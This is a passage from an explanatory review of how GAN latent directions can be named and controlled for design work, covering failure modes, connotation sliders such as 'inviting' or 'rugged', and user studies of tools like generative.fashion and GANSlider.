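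The correlation was 0.59 for brightness, 0.39 for vertical shifts, 0.37 for zoom and 0.28 for horizontal shifts. All four trends were statistically significant, but variety in the training data accounts for about a third of the differences between categories for brightness and less than a tenth for horizontal shifts. In MIT News' *Visualizing the world beyond the frame*, Jahanian said that a GAN's creativity "is limited by the diversity of images it learns from".

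That holds less strictly for colour in StyleGAN. The StyleGAN face model could turn faces green without changing their structure, although green faces do not occur naturally in its training photographs. So a fashion designer might well recolour a coat to a shade that no coat in the catalogue has. A new cut seems less likely to work, since StyleGAN did not preserve the exact shape of objects even when it only zoomed or shifted them.

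Adding edited copies of the training images, such as zoomed or shifted ones, extended the range on handwritten digits. Training the generator and the direction together extended it further. Neither worked on a harder set of small photographs. The approach also needs software that can make the edit, and no simple filter can add a set-in sleeve to a photograph of a strapless dress.

### Three failures that look alike

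In each of these cases, the designer sees the same problem, a slider that doesn't do what its label says. But the causes differ, and the remedy for one doesn't fix the others.

Correlated attributes are the easiest to recognise. For example, the sleeve direction also adds a print, and the youth direction turned faces female. The model can make a plain long-sleeved dress, and the designer can often get one by subtracting the print direction, leaving the later layers out of the edit or choosing better-matched examples.

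A locally valid direction works for some designs but not for others. The sleeve direction may lengthen the sleeves of fitted dresses but widen the body of a kimono, where sleeve and body are cut differently. Subtracting a print direction would not help. The kimono needs a different direction, as the women with glasses did in Concept Lens.

Sometimes no direction produces the change a designer wants, because the model cannot make the design. If every raincoat in the training set has a hood, a "no hood" slider may do nothing to a raincoat, or may turn it into another kind of coat. The fire engine is an example, and the kittens probably are too, their eyes staying open because the training data lacked kittens with closed eyes. The remedy is more training data.

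The last two are the hardest to tell apart, because in both the slider works on some designs and not on others. To check, the designer can take a photograph of the wanted design and use GAN inversion to search for its code. If the closest match is a hoodless raincoat, the model can make one and the designer needs a better direction. If the closest match has a hood, the model probably can't make a hoodless one. The search should stay within $w$, since a larger space can reproduce pictures that the model would not normally make.

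*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) also distinguishes, for generative models in general, between the quality of what a model can produce and how well users can steer it to those outputs. A model that produces better images is not necessarily easier to control. In the paper's user study, text-to-image models were consistently hard to steer.

### Directions that depend on the design

Because a direction may be valid only near certain codes, several groups let it vary from code to code. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) gave a geometric reason for this in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*. StyleGAN's mapping network produces only some of the possible $w$ codes, and these can be pictured as a curved sheet in a larger space. Moving along a straight global direction soon leaves the sheet, and the images degrade.

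Their method, Local Basis, calculates how small changes to $z$ move $w$ at one code, and takes the directions in which $w$ moves most. They proved that this is the same as running PCA on nearby codes, which is also the idea behind LatentGandr. Local Basis takes about 0.05 seconds per code. When they moved faces 12 units along the strongest directions, GANSpace's and SeFa's images deteriorated badly, while Local Basis's deteriorated much less.

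Choi and colleagues also measured whether the strongest directions agree from one code to another. They compared the subspaces that the directions span, using the angles $\theta_i$ between them:

$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2 + \dots + \theta_k^2}$$

The distance is zero if both codes vary within the same subspace. It was small for neighbouring codes and much larger for codes picked at random, so the latent space is warped. But the local directions at two random codes still agreed more than two random sets of directions would. GANSpace's global directions were also closer to the typical local directions than the local directions at two random codes were to each other. Global directions therefore capture some of the latent space's real structure, but not all of it.

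*Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) explains that methods that look for an ideal set of global directions can have only limited success if the latent space has no such set. *Finding the global semantic representation in GAN through Frechet Mean* (2022) looks for the best available set with a Fréchet mean, a kind of average that works in curved spaces.

Local directions are hard for a designer to name because each dress gets its own list, so the direction for "sleeve length" has to be identified again each time. Choi and colleagues match directions by similarity, which works over short distances. In another experiment, they used StyleCLIP's global direction for "old" as a guide and recalculated the local directions at every step. The straight path added only wrinkles before the image collapsed, while the guided path produced varied and realistic ageing.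 Combining the two kinds of direction seems the most promising approach, because the global direction supplies the name and the local ones adapt it to the design. However, the evidence consists of example images.

Wu and colleagues argue that a change to $w$ is usually entangled because it alters the style parameters of whole layers, while a single style channel acts on one filter. They also measured completeness, the degree to which a single dimension controls each attribute. Style parameters scored 0.87, against 0.57 for $w$ and 0.21 for $z$. Their test for local channels is one of the few direct checks of consistency across many starting images, but it confirms only where a channel acts, so a channel that always acts on a car's wheels could still change their size on one car and their spokes on another.

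Whether paths need to be curved seems to depend on the attribute. Tzelepis and colleagues chose curved paths in WarpedGANSpace, but Jahanian and colleagues found that straight paths did about as well as curved ones for zooms, shifts and colour changes. The straight paths undershot the target somewhat but kept the images more realistic.

Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues got a different result with other attributes in *Latent Transformations via NeuralODEs for GAN-based Image Editing*. They suspected that researchers had settled on straight directions because most tests used faces, where straight directions work well. So they trained StyleGAN2 on two sets of computer-generated images in which every factor is known, such as an object's shape and colour and the position of the robot arm holding it. They then trained a small neural network to change the chosen attribute and leave the others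 alone. The network sets the direction at each point of the path, so the path can curve. Straight directions either failed for part of the latent space or changed more of the other attributes, while the curved paths gave reasonable control of every attribute tested. Much of what designers adjust, such as the cut of a sleeve, is probably more like an object's shape than a zoom. But the method needs a labelled attribute and about half an hour of training for each path.

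### A test on design data

Most of this evidence comes from faces, animals and rendered objects, and nobody seems to have compared the approaches on garments or products. Khrulkov and colleagues' experiment is a good model for such a comparison because they knew the true value of every factor. Owaki and colleagues' car wheels would be suitable test data, since a program draws each wheel from nine known parameters.

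The test would involve training a GAN on pictures of the wheels and a second network to read the nine parameters from a picture. The next step would be to try changing one parameter at a time from many starting wheels, using a global direction, a local direction, a single style channel and a curved path in turn. Two measures from Khrulkov and colleagues would score the results. Control is the share of starting designs that reach the target value, and the second measure is how much the remaining attributes vary along the way. For a rim with four possible styles, the second measure is 0 if the style never changes and $\log 2 / \log 4 = 0.5$ if the path spends half its length in each of two styles. Wu and colleagues' Attribute Dependency, which measures how much an edit disturbs other attributes, could serve the same purpose.

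Evaluations should report results for each type of design, because an average can hide failure on one type. If a sleeve direction worked on 95% of 900 fitted dresses and 10% of 100 wrap dresses, it would work on 86.5% of the dresses overall but be of little use to a designer of wrap dresses.

The researchers should also leave some combinations out of the training set, such as thin spokes with a wide rim. If every method failed only on those wheels, the cause would be missing data. If the global direction failed on wheels that the local or curved ones could change, it would be valid only locally, and the more complex methods would be justified. If the global direction worked nearly everywhere else, the simple view would be right, at least for wheels. Because chance affects training so much, the researchers would need to repeat all of this on several models trained from different starting points.

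A network that reads parameters can't measure whether people would understand the label. Testing that would require designers to read the name, look at a wheel they haven't seen before, and predict how the slider will change it.

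## Can a latent direction carry connotation and feeling?

A program can measure a sleeve or a spoke, so it can check whether a slider changes it. But designers also call a chair inviting, a house cold or a jacket rugged. These words describe what an object suggests to people (its connotation) or how it makes them feel, which no program can measure from the picture alone.

People sometimes describe a GAN's images in terms of connotation and feeling. In a study by Schwettmann and colleagues, one crowdworker wrote that a room had become "better organized and more inviting", although the words people recognised most reliably were colours. To find a direction for such a quality, researchers usually ask people to rate many pictures, train a network to predict the ratings, and then look for changes to the latent code that raise the predicted rating.

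### GANalyze: a direction that raises a score

Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, did this for memorability, aesthetic quality and emotional valence, which is how positive or negative the feelings are that an image evokes. They chose these properties because nobody has a concrete definition of what they look like. Their method needs a generator and an assessor $A$, a network that gives any image a score. It learns one direction $d$ for all images:

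$$d^* = \arg\min_d \; \mathbb{E}_{z,y,\alpha}\left[\big(A(G(z+\alpha d;\,y)) - (A(G(z;\,y)) + \alpha)\big)^2\right]$$

Here $y$ is the category of image, such as a cheeseburger, and $\alpha$ is the amount by which the score should rise. If a picture scores 0.50 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the edited picture should score 0.70. If the edited picture scores 0.64 instead, the squared error is $0.06^2 = 0.0036$. Training adjusts $d$ to make the average squared error small over 400,000 random codes, and leaves the generator (a BigGAN) and the assessor unchanged.

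The assessor for memorability was MemNet, a network that predicts how likely people are to remember a photograph. On 1,500 new starting images, its score rose by 0.68 for each unit of $\alpha$; a perfect direction would give 1. As the score rose, cheeseburgers became rounder and brighter, subjects grew and moved to the centre, clutter disappeared, and objects that come in several colours tended to turn red. The aesthetics direction changed depth of field, palette and lighting. The valence direction made images more colourful and skies bluer, and reversing it often turned the subject's gaze away from the camera.

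Goetschalckx and colleagues then tested the memorability direction on people. Crowdworkers watched a stream of 215 images, each shown for 0.6 seconds, and pressed a key when one repeated. They caught more repeats at each higher value of $\alpha$. The log odds of catching a repeat rose by 1.92 per unit of $\alpha$, so going from $-0.2$ to $0.2$ multiplied the odds by $e^{0.4 \times 1.92}$, or about 2.2. If workers caught 60% of repeats at the low end, they would catch about 76% at the high end. Realism doesn't seem to explain this, since workers told generated images from real ones equally well at every value of $\alpha$.

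This is good evidence that a straight direction can change a response in people. But memorability is unusually easy to test, because a person either recognizes a repeated image or doesn't. For aesthetics and valence, the only evidence is the assessor network's own score, which rose by 0.72 and 0.44 per unit of $\alpha$. Nobody rated whether the pictures were more beautiful or more cheerful. Because the directions were trained to raise these scores, the increases show only that the training worked. In MIT News' *What makes an image memorable*, Andonian contrasted GANs with design software, which can adjust an image's brightness but not its memorability or aesthetic appeal. For aesthetic appeal, that claim goes beyond what the experiment tested.

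Kocasari, Bag and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties*, found that different visual changes can raise an image's score for the same property. They trained three directions at once for each property, penalising directions that resembled each other. All three raised the assessor's score by similar amounts, but produced different backgrounds, colours and positions. To raise valence, their method tended to make the subject squarer and more central, while GANalyze's direction did the opposite. A designer using a slider called "more cheerful" would therefore know what score to expect, but not how the picture would change. Having several directions may still be useful to a designer looking for ideas.

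### Evil shoes and minimal cats

Semiotics is the study of how signs and objects convey meaning. In *Visualizing Semiotics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Osmany (2023) gives the example of a spacecraft, which is a fast vessel but also brings to mind scientific progress and alien life. Osmany applied the GANalyze method to such meanings, again in BigGAN. For the assessor, Osmany trained a classifier for four adjectives ("radiant", "minimal", "evil" and "dense") on 6,400 images per word from web searches.

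The "radiant" direction changed the brightness and colour of the whole picture but not the contours. Osmany points out that ordinary software can make the same edit. "Evil" cats had longer ears, a different posture and gleaming eyes. "Evil" running shoes became warmer and more brightly coloured, although Osmany had expected evil images to be dark. Moving one shoe in the opposite direction turned it into a robed figure, which Osmany read as religious while calling the observation "presently subjective". "Minimal" cats looked flat and cartoon-like.

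Osmany reports no ratings by other people, so these readings are one person's. The classifier is also a weak judge. If its four probabilities add up to 1, as they normally do in such a network, "evil" means only "more like the evil pictures than like the other three sets". Suppose a shoe's raw scores are 1 for evil, 2 for minimal and 0 for the others. The probability of "evil" is

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^2 + e^0 + e^0} = 0.22$$

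Lowering the minimal score to 0 and changing nothing else raises the probability to 0.48, although the shoe looks no more evil.

The "minimal" shoes became flatter and more graphic, like the cats, so the direction changed the style of the picture. But a shoe designer who asked for a minimal shoe would probably mean fewer panels and seams.

### People as judges

Letting people steer the model avoids relying on a doubtful assessor. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) reduced a StyleGAN face model to its ten strongest PCA directions. Each participant adjusted one direction until the face best fitted a target description, and the next participant started from that face and adjusted another. One pass through all ten directions produced faces that a separate group of 179 Americans rated as good matches. So a few ordinary directions can reach a subjective target, at least for faces. However, the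 method produces a typical face for the description, not a slider that would change any given face.

*Visualising and understanding human evaluation of house facades* (Pohlmann, Tawil and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to a designer's question. The researchers collected 2,000 images of houses, and 204 people rated them online on hominess, safety, invitingness, relaxation and perceived price, with ten people rating each house. The researchers then trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for small training sets, on the images and ratings. They used it to generate 2,000 artificial houses with target levels of the five qualities, and a new group of 204 people rated those.

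The new ratings matched the targets in the statistical analysis. This is better evidence than a rising assessor score, because new people judged new pictures. It shows that "inviting" can work as an input to a GAN, though here the input was a training label rather than a direction found afterwards. Pohlmann and colleagues also looked for features of the generated houses that went with the ratings. Naturalness, size, complexity and the number of openings seemed potentially relevant.

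Inspection by eye cannot separate these features, but a GAN can help. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Generative Image Models for Evaluating Architectural Design* explains that artificial images let researchers change particular features systematically, which is difficult with photographs of real houses. In a follow-up, Pohlmann and colleagues used StyleGAN's style mixing to combine the architecture of some houses with the colours and light of others. They made 900 images that covered five architectural features (house size, roof shape, number of windows, and whether the garage and entrance doors were visible) and 16 simple visual ones, such as brightness. A total of 303 people rated the houses on the same five scales and on how much each house resembled a face.

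People rated a house as more inviting and safer if it had two floors and if its image had more green pixels, more varied saturation and brightness, and lower contrast. Together the features explained up to 54% of the variance in ratings, and architectural features accounted for the larger share. The 54% was for price, the most concrete scale.

The green pixels are a concern for architects because most of them probably come from lawns and trees. A slider for "inviting" might improve a house's rating by adding a hedge in front of it. The five scales may also overlap. In Coburn, Vartanian and colleagues (2020), 798 people rated 200 interiors, and three qualities (coherence, fascination and hominess) explained 90% of the variance in the ratings. Sliders for hominess, invitingness and relaxation may therefore do nearly the same thing.

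### A map of predicted liking

Sardenberg, Guatelli and Becker (2023), in *A walk through the latent space using computational aesthetics as a compass*, wanted to guide architects towards the appealing parts of a latent space. They trained StyleGAN2 on 3,891 pictures of architectural pavilions from Google Images and generated 1,000 new ones. Their scoring builds on a formula that the mathematician G. D. Birkhoff proposed in 1933:

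$$\text{aesthetic measure} = \frac{\text{order}}{\text{complexity}}$$

To adapt it to buildings, they used two segmentation programs to split each picture into parts, then counted the parts and the connections between them and measured the length of each connection. A small neural network used these numbers to predict how much a particular audience would like the picture.

The architect sees a three-dimensional map in which similar pavilions lie close together and height shows predicted liking. The architect can zoom in or show only the highest-scoring pavilions. The map makes a large collection easier to browse, but it has little to do with latent directions. Its horizontal positions come from counts of parts and connections, not latent codes, so neighbours on the map may be far apart in latent space. An architect can use the map to find a well-liked pavilion, but cannot turn a given pavilion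 into a better-liked one by moving uphill on the map.

The predictions also need more testing. Sardenberg and colleagues report 95% accuracy with both segmentation programs, compared with 78% and 61% with each program alone, but the comparison covers six images. With one program alone, the network predicted 7.61 for a pavilion that people had rated 3.00. The network's inputs describe only parts and connections, so it cannot distinguish a timber pavilion from a steel one with the same layout. Sardenberg and colleagues report no trial with architects.

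### Drones and bicycles

Researchers can also use ratings to choose a generator's training data. In *Generative Adversarial Networks and Data Clustering for Likable Drone Design*, 379 people rated drones for likability from 1 to 5, and average ratings ranged from 2.20 to 4.07. The researchers grouped the drones and used StyleGAN2-ADA to generate new ones from the likable group. This method doesn't need a latent direction, but it gives the designer no way to make an existing drone more likable.

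*Guiding the Latent Space of Generative Models based on Subjective Human Factors* (Chiotti, 2025) offers control over how usable a generated bicycle looks, using a variational autoencoder instead of a GAN. Chiotti collected crowd ratings of how usable different bicycles looked, then estimated how densely the usable and unusable ones lie around each point in latent space by placing a bell-shaped bump on every rated bicycle and averaging the bumps.

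Suppose a latent space has one dimension, with usable bicycles at 0 and 1 and an unusable one at 3. The density of each class is the average of the bumps $e^{-(z-z_i)^2/2}$ centred on its examples $z_i$. At $z = 1$ the usable density is $(0.61 + 1)/2 = 0.80$ and the unusable density is 0.14, so a bicycle there is probably usable. Moving a bicycle's latent code towards higher usable density should improve the design. The designer can decide how far to move it, or choose a second bicycle as inspiration and explore the designs between the two.

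A classifier that used the bicycles' latent codes was right 75% of the time. A second classifier, which used their physical dimensions, reached 95% and showed that three dimensions, including saddle height, largely determined the ratings. Chiotti used this second classifier to confirm that the edited bicycles were more usable. Because it was trained on the same crowd's ratings, the check shows that the edits agree with those ratings, but new riders might still disagree. Usability is also a judgement about function rather than a feeling, and since it depends mainly on three dimensions, a designer could adjust those directly.

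### What a rising rating proves

In all these studies, a direction or label reflects whatever went with high ratings in one set of pictures. Every edit has to change something visible, so an inviting house can reasonably differ from a cold one in its windows or colours. The problem arises when one obvious feature accounts for the whole difference, especially one that the designer could change directly or that isn't part of the object.

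Suppose that one step along an "inviting" direction raises a house's average rating by 0.6 points and adds 10 percentage points of green. If a separate experiment finds that each percentage point of green alone adds 0.05, the rest of the edit contributes

$$0.6 - 10 \times 0.05 = 0.1$$

The direction is then mostly a greenery slider. This simple subtraction assumes that the effects add up, which they may not.

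Goetschalckx and colleagues made such a comparison for memorability. They trained another direction only to enlarge the subject, and set its range by eye so that subjects grew about as much as they did under the memorability direction. Enlarging the subject raised the log odds of noticing a repeated image by 0.11 per unit of $\alpha$. This raises the odds by about 19% over the whole range from $-0.8$ to $0.8$, whereas the memorability direction more than doubled them. Size therefore explains only a small part of the effect. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for directions that make a house look inviting or a shoe look evil.

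Image quality can mislead in a similar way. Dang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *CogBlender* that GANalyze's images degraded severely when pushed across the full range of memorability. One example shows a dog with a distorted face. If the "cold" end of a slider produces warped houses, people may rate them as uninviting because they are warped.

### Readings that differ between groups

An average rating can hide disagreement. If five people rate a house 7 for invitingness and five rate it 3, its average is 5, the same as for a house that all ten rated 5. A GAN trained on the averages is given the same rating for both houses.

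Some of this disagreement is between groups of people. Weinberger and Garside (2022) note that people with autism have different preferences for buildings, and that prior experience, personality and culture may also affect how people respond. In Hsu and colleagues' work on telephones, looking "mature" was associated with being liked among designers but hardly among users. *New study suggests the brain applies different standards of beauty* (Dolan, 2026) describes a comparison of historical facades and paintings in which architects and painters weighed symmetry and complexity differently. An assessor trained on judgements of art may therefore be a poor guide to buildings.

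People agree about some feelings more than others. Dang and colleagues steered a text-to-image model towards target levels of valence (how pleasant the feeling is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much in control the viewer feels). When thirty people rated the images, the correlation between target and rating was 0.89 for valence, 0.81 for arousal and 0.59 for dominance. For Nano Banana 2, a Google image model given the targets in words, the correlations were 0.88, 0.55 and 0.15. Describing the target in words therefore worked about as well as their method for valence. Dang and colleagues left out aesthetics because judgements of it depend more on personal experience and culture. Their method also changes facial expressions, body language and composition, none of which help with an image of a chair on a white background.

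Connotations that rest on convention are harder still. *On Semiotic-Grounded Interpretive Evaluation of Generative Art* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between icons, symbols and indices. An icon resembles what it stands for, as a shell-shaped handbag resembles a shell. A symbol relies on a convention, so a white dress stands for a wedding in some countries and mourning in others. An index has a factual connection to what it stands for, as worn elbows on a jacket do to long use.

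To test how well software judges such meanings, Jiang and Chen worked with 12 experts on prompts about established motifs from several religious and artistic traditions. Sixteen image generators produced 935 pictures, five for each prompt, and the experts compared them in pairs, choosing the one that better conveyed the intended meaning. The rank correlation with the experts' choices was only 0.04 for CLIP scores and 0.03 for a widely used aesthetic predictor, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Four of the existing evaluators also matched human judgments mainly on pictures that convey meaning through resemblance.

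To choose between two pictures, Jiang and Chen's own system, SemJudge, first uses a multimodal language model to write out what the prompt and the parts of each picture mean. Its correlation was 0.53 to 0.75, depending on the language model, close to the 0.79 of a majority vote of non-experts. A designer could use a system like this to check whether a direction conveys what its label says. Training the direction with it would be harder. Goetschalckx, Andonian and Wagemans (2021), in *Generative adversarial networks unlock new methods for cognitive science*, explain that GANalyze needs a score with gradients, meaning that software can calculate which small change would raise it, whereas SemJudge returns a choice with written reasons.

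Even the human standard is loose. Jiang and Chen used 38,155 judgements by non-experts to remove comparisons on which people disagreed too much. Agreement on the rest was 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from guessing. If the two answers are equally common, $p_e$ is 0.5 and $p_o$ is 0.79, so two people would disagree about one picture pair in about five. On questions about what the pictures meant, experts were right 93% of the time and non-experts 82%. Jiang and Chen add that minority traditions and contemporary conceptual art may be poorly covered, mainly because it is hard to get stable shared judgements about them. Fashion has the same difficulty, since a jacket's meaning can be recent and specific to one group of people.

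### Evidence that a connotation holds

Suppose a fashion house has a direction for "rugged" jackets. Researchers could test it by applying it to many starting jackets and showing the results to people whose ratings were not used in training. Each person should see only one version of each jacket, as in GANalyze's memory game, so that nobody can guess the purpose by comparing versions. If ratings for "rugged" rise steadily with $\alpha$, the direction has passed the easiest part of the test.

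The "rugged" direction should then raise ratings of ruggedness more than a simpler edit does. To test this, the researchers could make a second series that only darkens the jackets, or only adds pockets, by as much as the "rugged" direction does. They should also ask people how expensive and how attractive the jackets look. If those ratings rise along with ruggedness, the direction has probably just made the jackets look better. Rating realism separately would show whether the low end of the slider merely produces badly drawn jackets.

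The results should appear separately for each audience, such as the house's designers and its customers in two countries. A direction that works only for the customers could still be useful if the slider's label makes that clear.

A scale marked "rugged" also prompts people to look for ruggedness, so some participants should describe the jackets in their own words, as Schwettmann and colleagues' crowdworkers did. If "rugged", "tough" or "hard-wearing" comes up more often for the edited jackets than for the originals, people see the connotation without being prompted. The last step is to make one of the jackets and let people handle it, since a jacket that looks rugged in a picture may feel flimsy.

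## Do readable controls help designers?

A direction may not help anyone design a better dress, even if its name is accurate and it works on every dress. Most tests so far have examined the directions themselves or asked people to copy a target image. Few researchers have given readable controls to designers working on a design task.

Design researchers often distinguish divergent ideation, which produces many different ideas, from convergent ideation, which narrows them down and refines a few. Davis and colleagues treat both as movement through the design space, with long jumps between distant designs for divergent ideation and small steps around one design for convergent ideation. On this account, random samples should help with divergent ideation, and named directions should help with convergent ideation because they change one feature without changing the rest. The researchers built generative.fashion,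 the dress tool mentioned earlier, to support both.

### A canvas with named axes

The tool uses StyleGAN2-ADA, which the researchers trained from scratch on fashion images with German descriptions. They found latent directions with PCA, as in GANSpace, and kept those that recognisably changed a feature such as sleeve length, pattern or colour.

A user starts from a randomly generated dress or uploads a photograph, for which the software finds a latent code by GAN inversion. The first version also let users type a description, then generated random dresses and used CLIP to pick the closest matches. The user can then blend two dresses in a mixing panel or place one on the design canvas, whose two axes each stand for a direction chosen from a menu, such as sleeve length or pattern. The dress's position sets how far its code moves along each direction. Each time the designer drops the dress,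 a picture of that variant stays on the canvas.

### Seven fashion apprentices

Davis and colleagues first tested the tool with seven fashion design apprentices, aged 17 to 25, at a vocational school. The apprentices worked in small groups to make a book of dress designs for an imagined client, and each then sketched a final dress. They took turns using generative.fashion for 10 to 15 minutes while the others searched the web as usual.

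All seven apprentices mainly used the tool to refine one idea. A typical apprentice typed "classic gray dress", looked at the result, added "with black buttons", made a few small changes and copied the dress into the book. All seven criticised the image quality. Some found the pictures small and blurry, and others said details such as particular buttons were missing.

The researchers suspected that the text box was limiting divergent ideation, because anyone who has to describe a dress before seeing one has already settled on an idea. They replaced it with two buttons that generate random dresses. The "traditional" button samples codes from a small region of the latent space and the "creative" button from a larger one.

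The same apprentices then tried the new version and a second tool, a text box connected to Stable Diffusion 2.1. One group started with each tool, and the groups later swapped. Each apprentice drew a sketch at the start and another after each tool. Six of the seven liked their generative.fashion sketch best and preferred working with that tool. Some valued being able to change the pattern and colour without altering the form of the dress, whereas in the Stable Diffusion tool even a small change to the prompt produced a completely new picture. Others had put the GAN's odder details, such as pointy shoulders and spiky sleeves, into their sketches. However, the apprentices found Stable Diffusion better for specific details, and one would have used it to look for a pocket or a sleeve.

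If the apprentices had no real preference, there would still be about a 6% chance of at least six of the seven favouring generative.fashion. The researchers who built the tool also led the discussions, which may have made criticism harder. *Fashioning the Future* (2023), an earlier account of the two studies by Davis, Wambsganss and colleagues, reports that neither tool replaced the apprentices' existing methods, such as searching Pinterest.

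Without the text box, the apprentices generated a wider variety of dresses and dragged them across larger areas of the canvas. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone designing readable controls, because it suggests that words can narrow a search when the designer has to supply them first. Naming an axis does not have this effect, since the designer can start from any dress. But by then the apprentices had also practised with the tool, and they had a different assignment and a simpler mixing panel, any of which could have contributed to the wider exploration.

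The named axes gave some apprentices enough control to develop a particular idea, but others were frustrated that they could not produce the dress they had in mind.

### Two online comparisons

For two larger studies, Davis and colleagues recruited people online who were studying or had studied art and design, architecture, communication or fashion. Only three people in each study came from fashion and textiles. Participants imagined they had about 15 minutes to find new dress designs for a buyer from the clothing chain Zara. They saved at least three designs with one tool, rated the tool, and then did the same with generative.fashion. The first tool was Google Images in one study, with 48 people, and the Stable Diffusion tool in the other, with 39.

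The main measure was the Creativity Support Index, a questionnaire that gives a tool a score out of 100. It covers six factors: enjoyment, exploration, collaboration, expressiveness, immersion, and whether the results were worth the effort. Participants also compare the factors in pairs and choose the one that matters more to them, which makes 15 comparisons. If $s_k$ is the score for a factor and $n_k$ is the number of times the participant chose it, the index is

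$$\text{CSI} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{6} n_k s_k$$

A factor that is chosen in all five of its comparisons counts for a third of the total. The table gives the index, two of its factors and some ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Google Images | generative.fashion | p | Stable Diffusion | generative.fashion | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Support Index | 65.1 | 71.9 | .028 | 59.0 | 66.6 | .036 |
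| Exploration | 73.2 | 77.7 | .18 | 66.0 | 71.5 | .14 |
| Expressiveness | 59.0 | 68.3 | .02 | 54.2 | 64.1 | .019 |
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.22 | 5.86 | .04 | 5.65 | 5.76 | .58 |
| Control over the designs (1–7) | 4.67 | 5.52 | .005 | 3.90 | 4.85 | .004 |
| Diversity of the designs (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.73 | .27 | 5.21 | 5.18 | .93 |
| Could produce the dress they had in mind (1–7) | 5.15 | 5.02 | .64 | 4.00 | 4.67 | .036 |

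On the index, generative.fashion scored higher than Google Images and Stable Diffusion, but the effects were fairly small, with standardised differences of 0.38 and 0.33 respectively. The 95% confidence interval for its lead, calculated from the reported statistics, runs from about 1 to 13 points in the first study and from 0.5 to 15 in the second. The tool scored 71.9 with one group of people and 66.6 with the other, a difference almost as large as its lead in either study.

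People felt more expressive and more in control with generative.fashion in both studies. Each study made 17 such comparisons, so about one would reach the 5% level by chance, but the result for control is unlikely to have occurred by chance in both. The tool's lead on exploration was not significant in either study, and participants were about equally satisfied with the diversity of their designs. The tool is meant to support the exploration of a design space, but these ratings fit better with the idea that people liked being able to steer.

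Google Images was easier to use than generative.fashion, and people could produce the dress they had in mind about as well with either tool. In written comments, some participants complained that many of the generated dresses did not look like dresses. One wanted filters for colour, fabric and length, which is a request for more named parameters.

### Why the named directions cannot take the credit

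Everyone in the online studies used generative.fashion second. Let $\tau$ be the true difference between the tools and $\pi$ the number of points that a tool gains from coming second. The measured lead is then

$$\text{lead when second} = \tau + \pi, \qquad \text{lead when first} = \tau - \pi$$

If half the participants had used the tools in each order, the average of the two groups' leads would have been the real lead, $\tau$. With only one order, nobody can separate the real lead from the effect of order. If coming second added 3 points to a tool's score, the real lead over Stable Diffusion was 4.6, not the measured 7.6. If people were tired and scored the second tool 3 points lower, the real lead was 10.6.

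The wording of the task could also have influenced the ratings. Before the second round, participants read that copyright law might protect their first designs, so they would have to use "an experimental tool that we've been developing". They also read that this tool didn't always produce perfect designs. They had already rated the first tool, so the text can't have changed those ratings. But they could have guessed from it which tool the researchers cared about, and it may have made them more forgiving of that tool's pictures.

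The comparison tool in the second study was also weak. Users could not keep part of a picture, mix two pictures or edit a region, and the base model is now several generations old. Davis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether GANs or diffusion models are better suited to creative work. They also note that their results do not cover diffusion tools that accept sketches or repaint part of an image.

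The GAN was also faster. Its server could make eight images in under a second, while the Stable Diffusion tool needed four seconds for one, even on a machine with roughly 12 times the performance. In 15 minutes, the GAN could make more than 7,000 images and the Stable Diffusion tool 225. Designers couldn't look at that many dresses, but dragging a design across a canvas is only practical if the picture updates quickly.

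The generative.fashion tool combined random generation, mixing, uploads and the canvas, and participants praised several of these features in their comments. None of the studies included a canvas whose axes were labelled "direction 1" and "direction 2" instead of "sleeve length" and "pattern". The ratings are self-reports, and nobody outside the studies judged whether the dresses were better. The studies therefore suggest that people enjoy the tool as a whole and feel in control of it, but they don't show how much the names contributed. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that they had no quantitative measure linking particular features to kinds of ideation, and suggest analysing usage logs.

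### What each extra slider costs

A larger experiment isolates the effects of two features of a slider interface, but not the effect of naming the sliders. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) asked 138 people recruited online to turn one face into another using a StyleGAN2 model. The sliders controlled the strongest PCA directions and had no labels. The software made each target by shifting every slider by a random amount, so a perfect solution always existed.

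Each person did the task with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 sliders, once with plain sliders and once with "filmstrips". A filmstrip shows five small pictures along the slider, so the user can see what each position will do to the current face. Half the participants began with each type.

Each additional slider increased the number of actions by about 19%, switches between sliders by 27%, and the time by about 22 seconds. People also ended up further from the target and found the task more demanding and frustrating. The 19% is best read as an average over the range tested, because the raw counts rose more steadily than a compounding 19% increase, which would mean nearly five times as many actions with ten sliders as with one.

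Participants also rated how easily they could interpret the sliders. Each extra slider multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 0.66. Suppose that half the people would rate a single slider as easy to interpret, which is odds of 1. With five sliders, the odds would be

$$0.66^4 \approx 0.19$$

so only about 16% would. Dang and colleagues recommend showing no more than three to five sliders at once. They expect that sliders with clearer meanings would cost less, but they did not test any. The canvas in generative.fashion has only two axes at a time, which keeps it well below this limit.

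Filmstrips made people's actions more purposeful. People took about 17% fewer actions and moved a slider past its correct position about 28% less often. With plain sliders, they tended to work down the list, and their first moves took them further from the target because they were finding out what each slider did. With filmstrips, they chose sliders more selectively, and their first moves no longer took them further from the target.

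Even so, filmstrips did not make people significantly faster or more accurate. Looking at the pictures takes time, and updating them took between 0.7 and 2.5 seconds, so waiting may have offset some of the benefit. Of the 51 people who commented on how interpretable the two types of slider were, 37% preferred the filmstrips and 8% the plain sliders. One person who preferred the plain sliders found the extra pictures distracting.

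Of the 78 people who replied when asked how to improve the interface, 35% wanted labels on the sliders, the most common request. Dang and colleagues conclude that the pictures taught people how to use a slider but didn't necessarily let them explain what it did. They suggest that a label could give the general idea and the pictures the specific effect. That seems plausible, and the students who tried LatentGandr also asked for labels. But these requests don't show that people work better with labels, and GANzilla's participants learned unnamed directions well enough by testing them on several faces.

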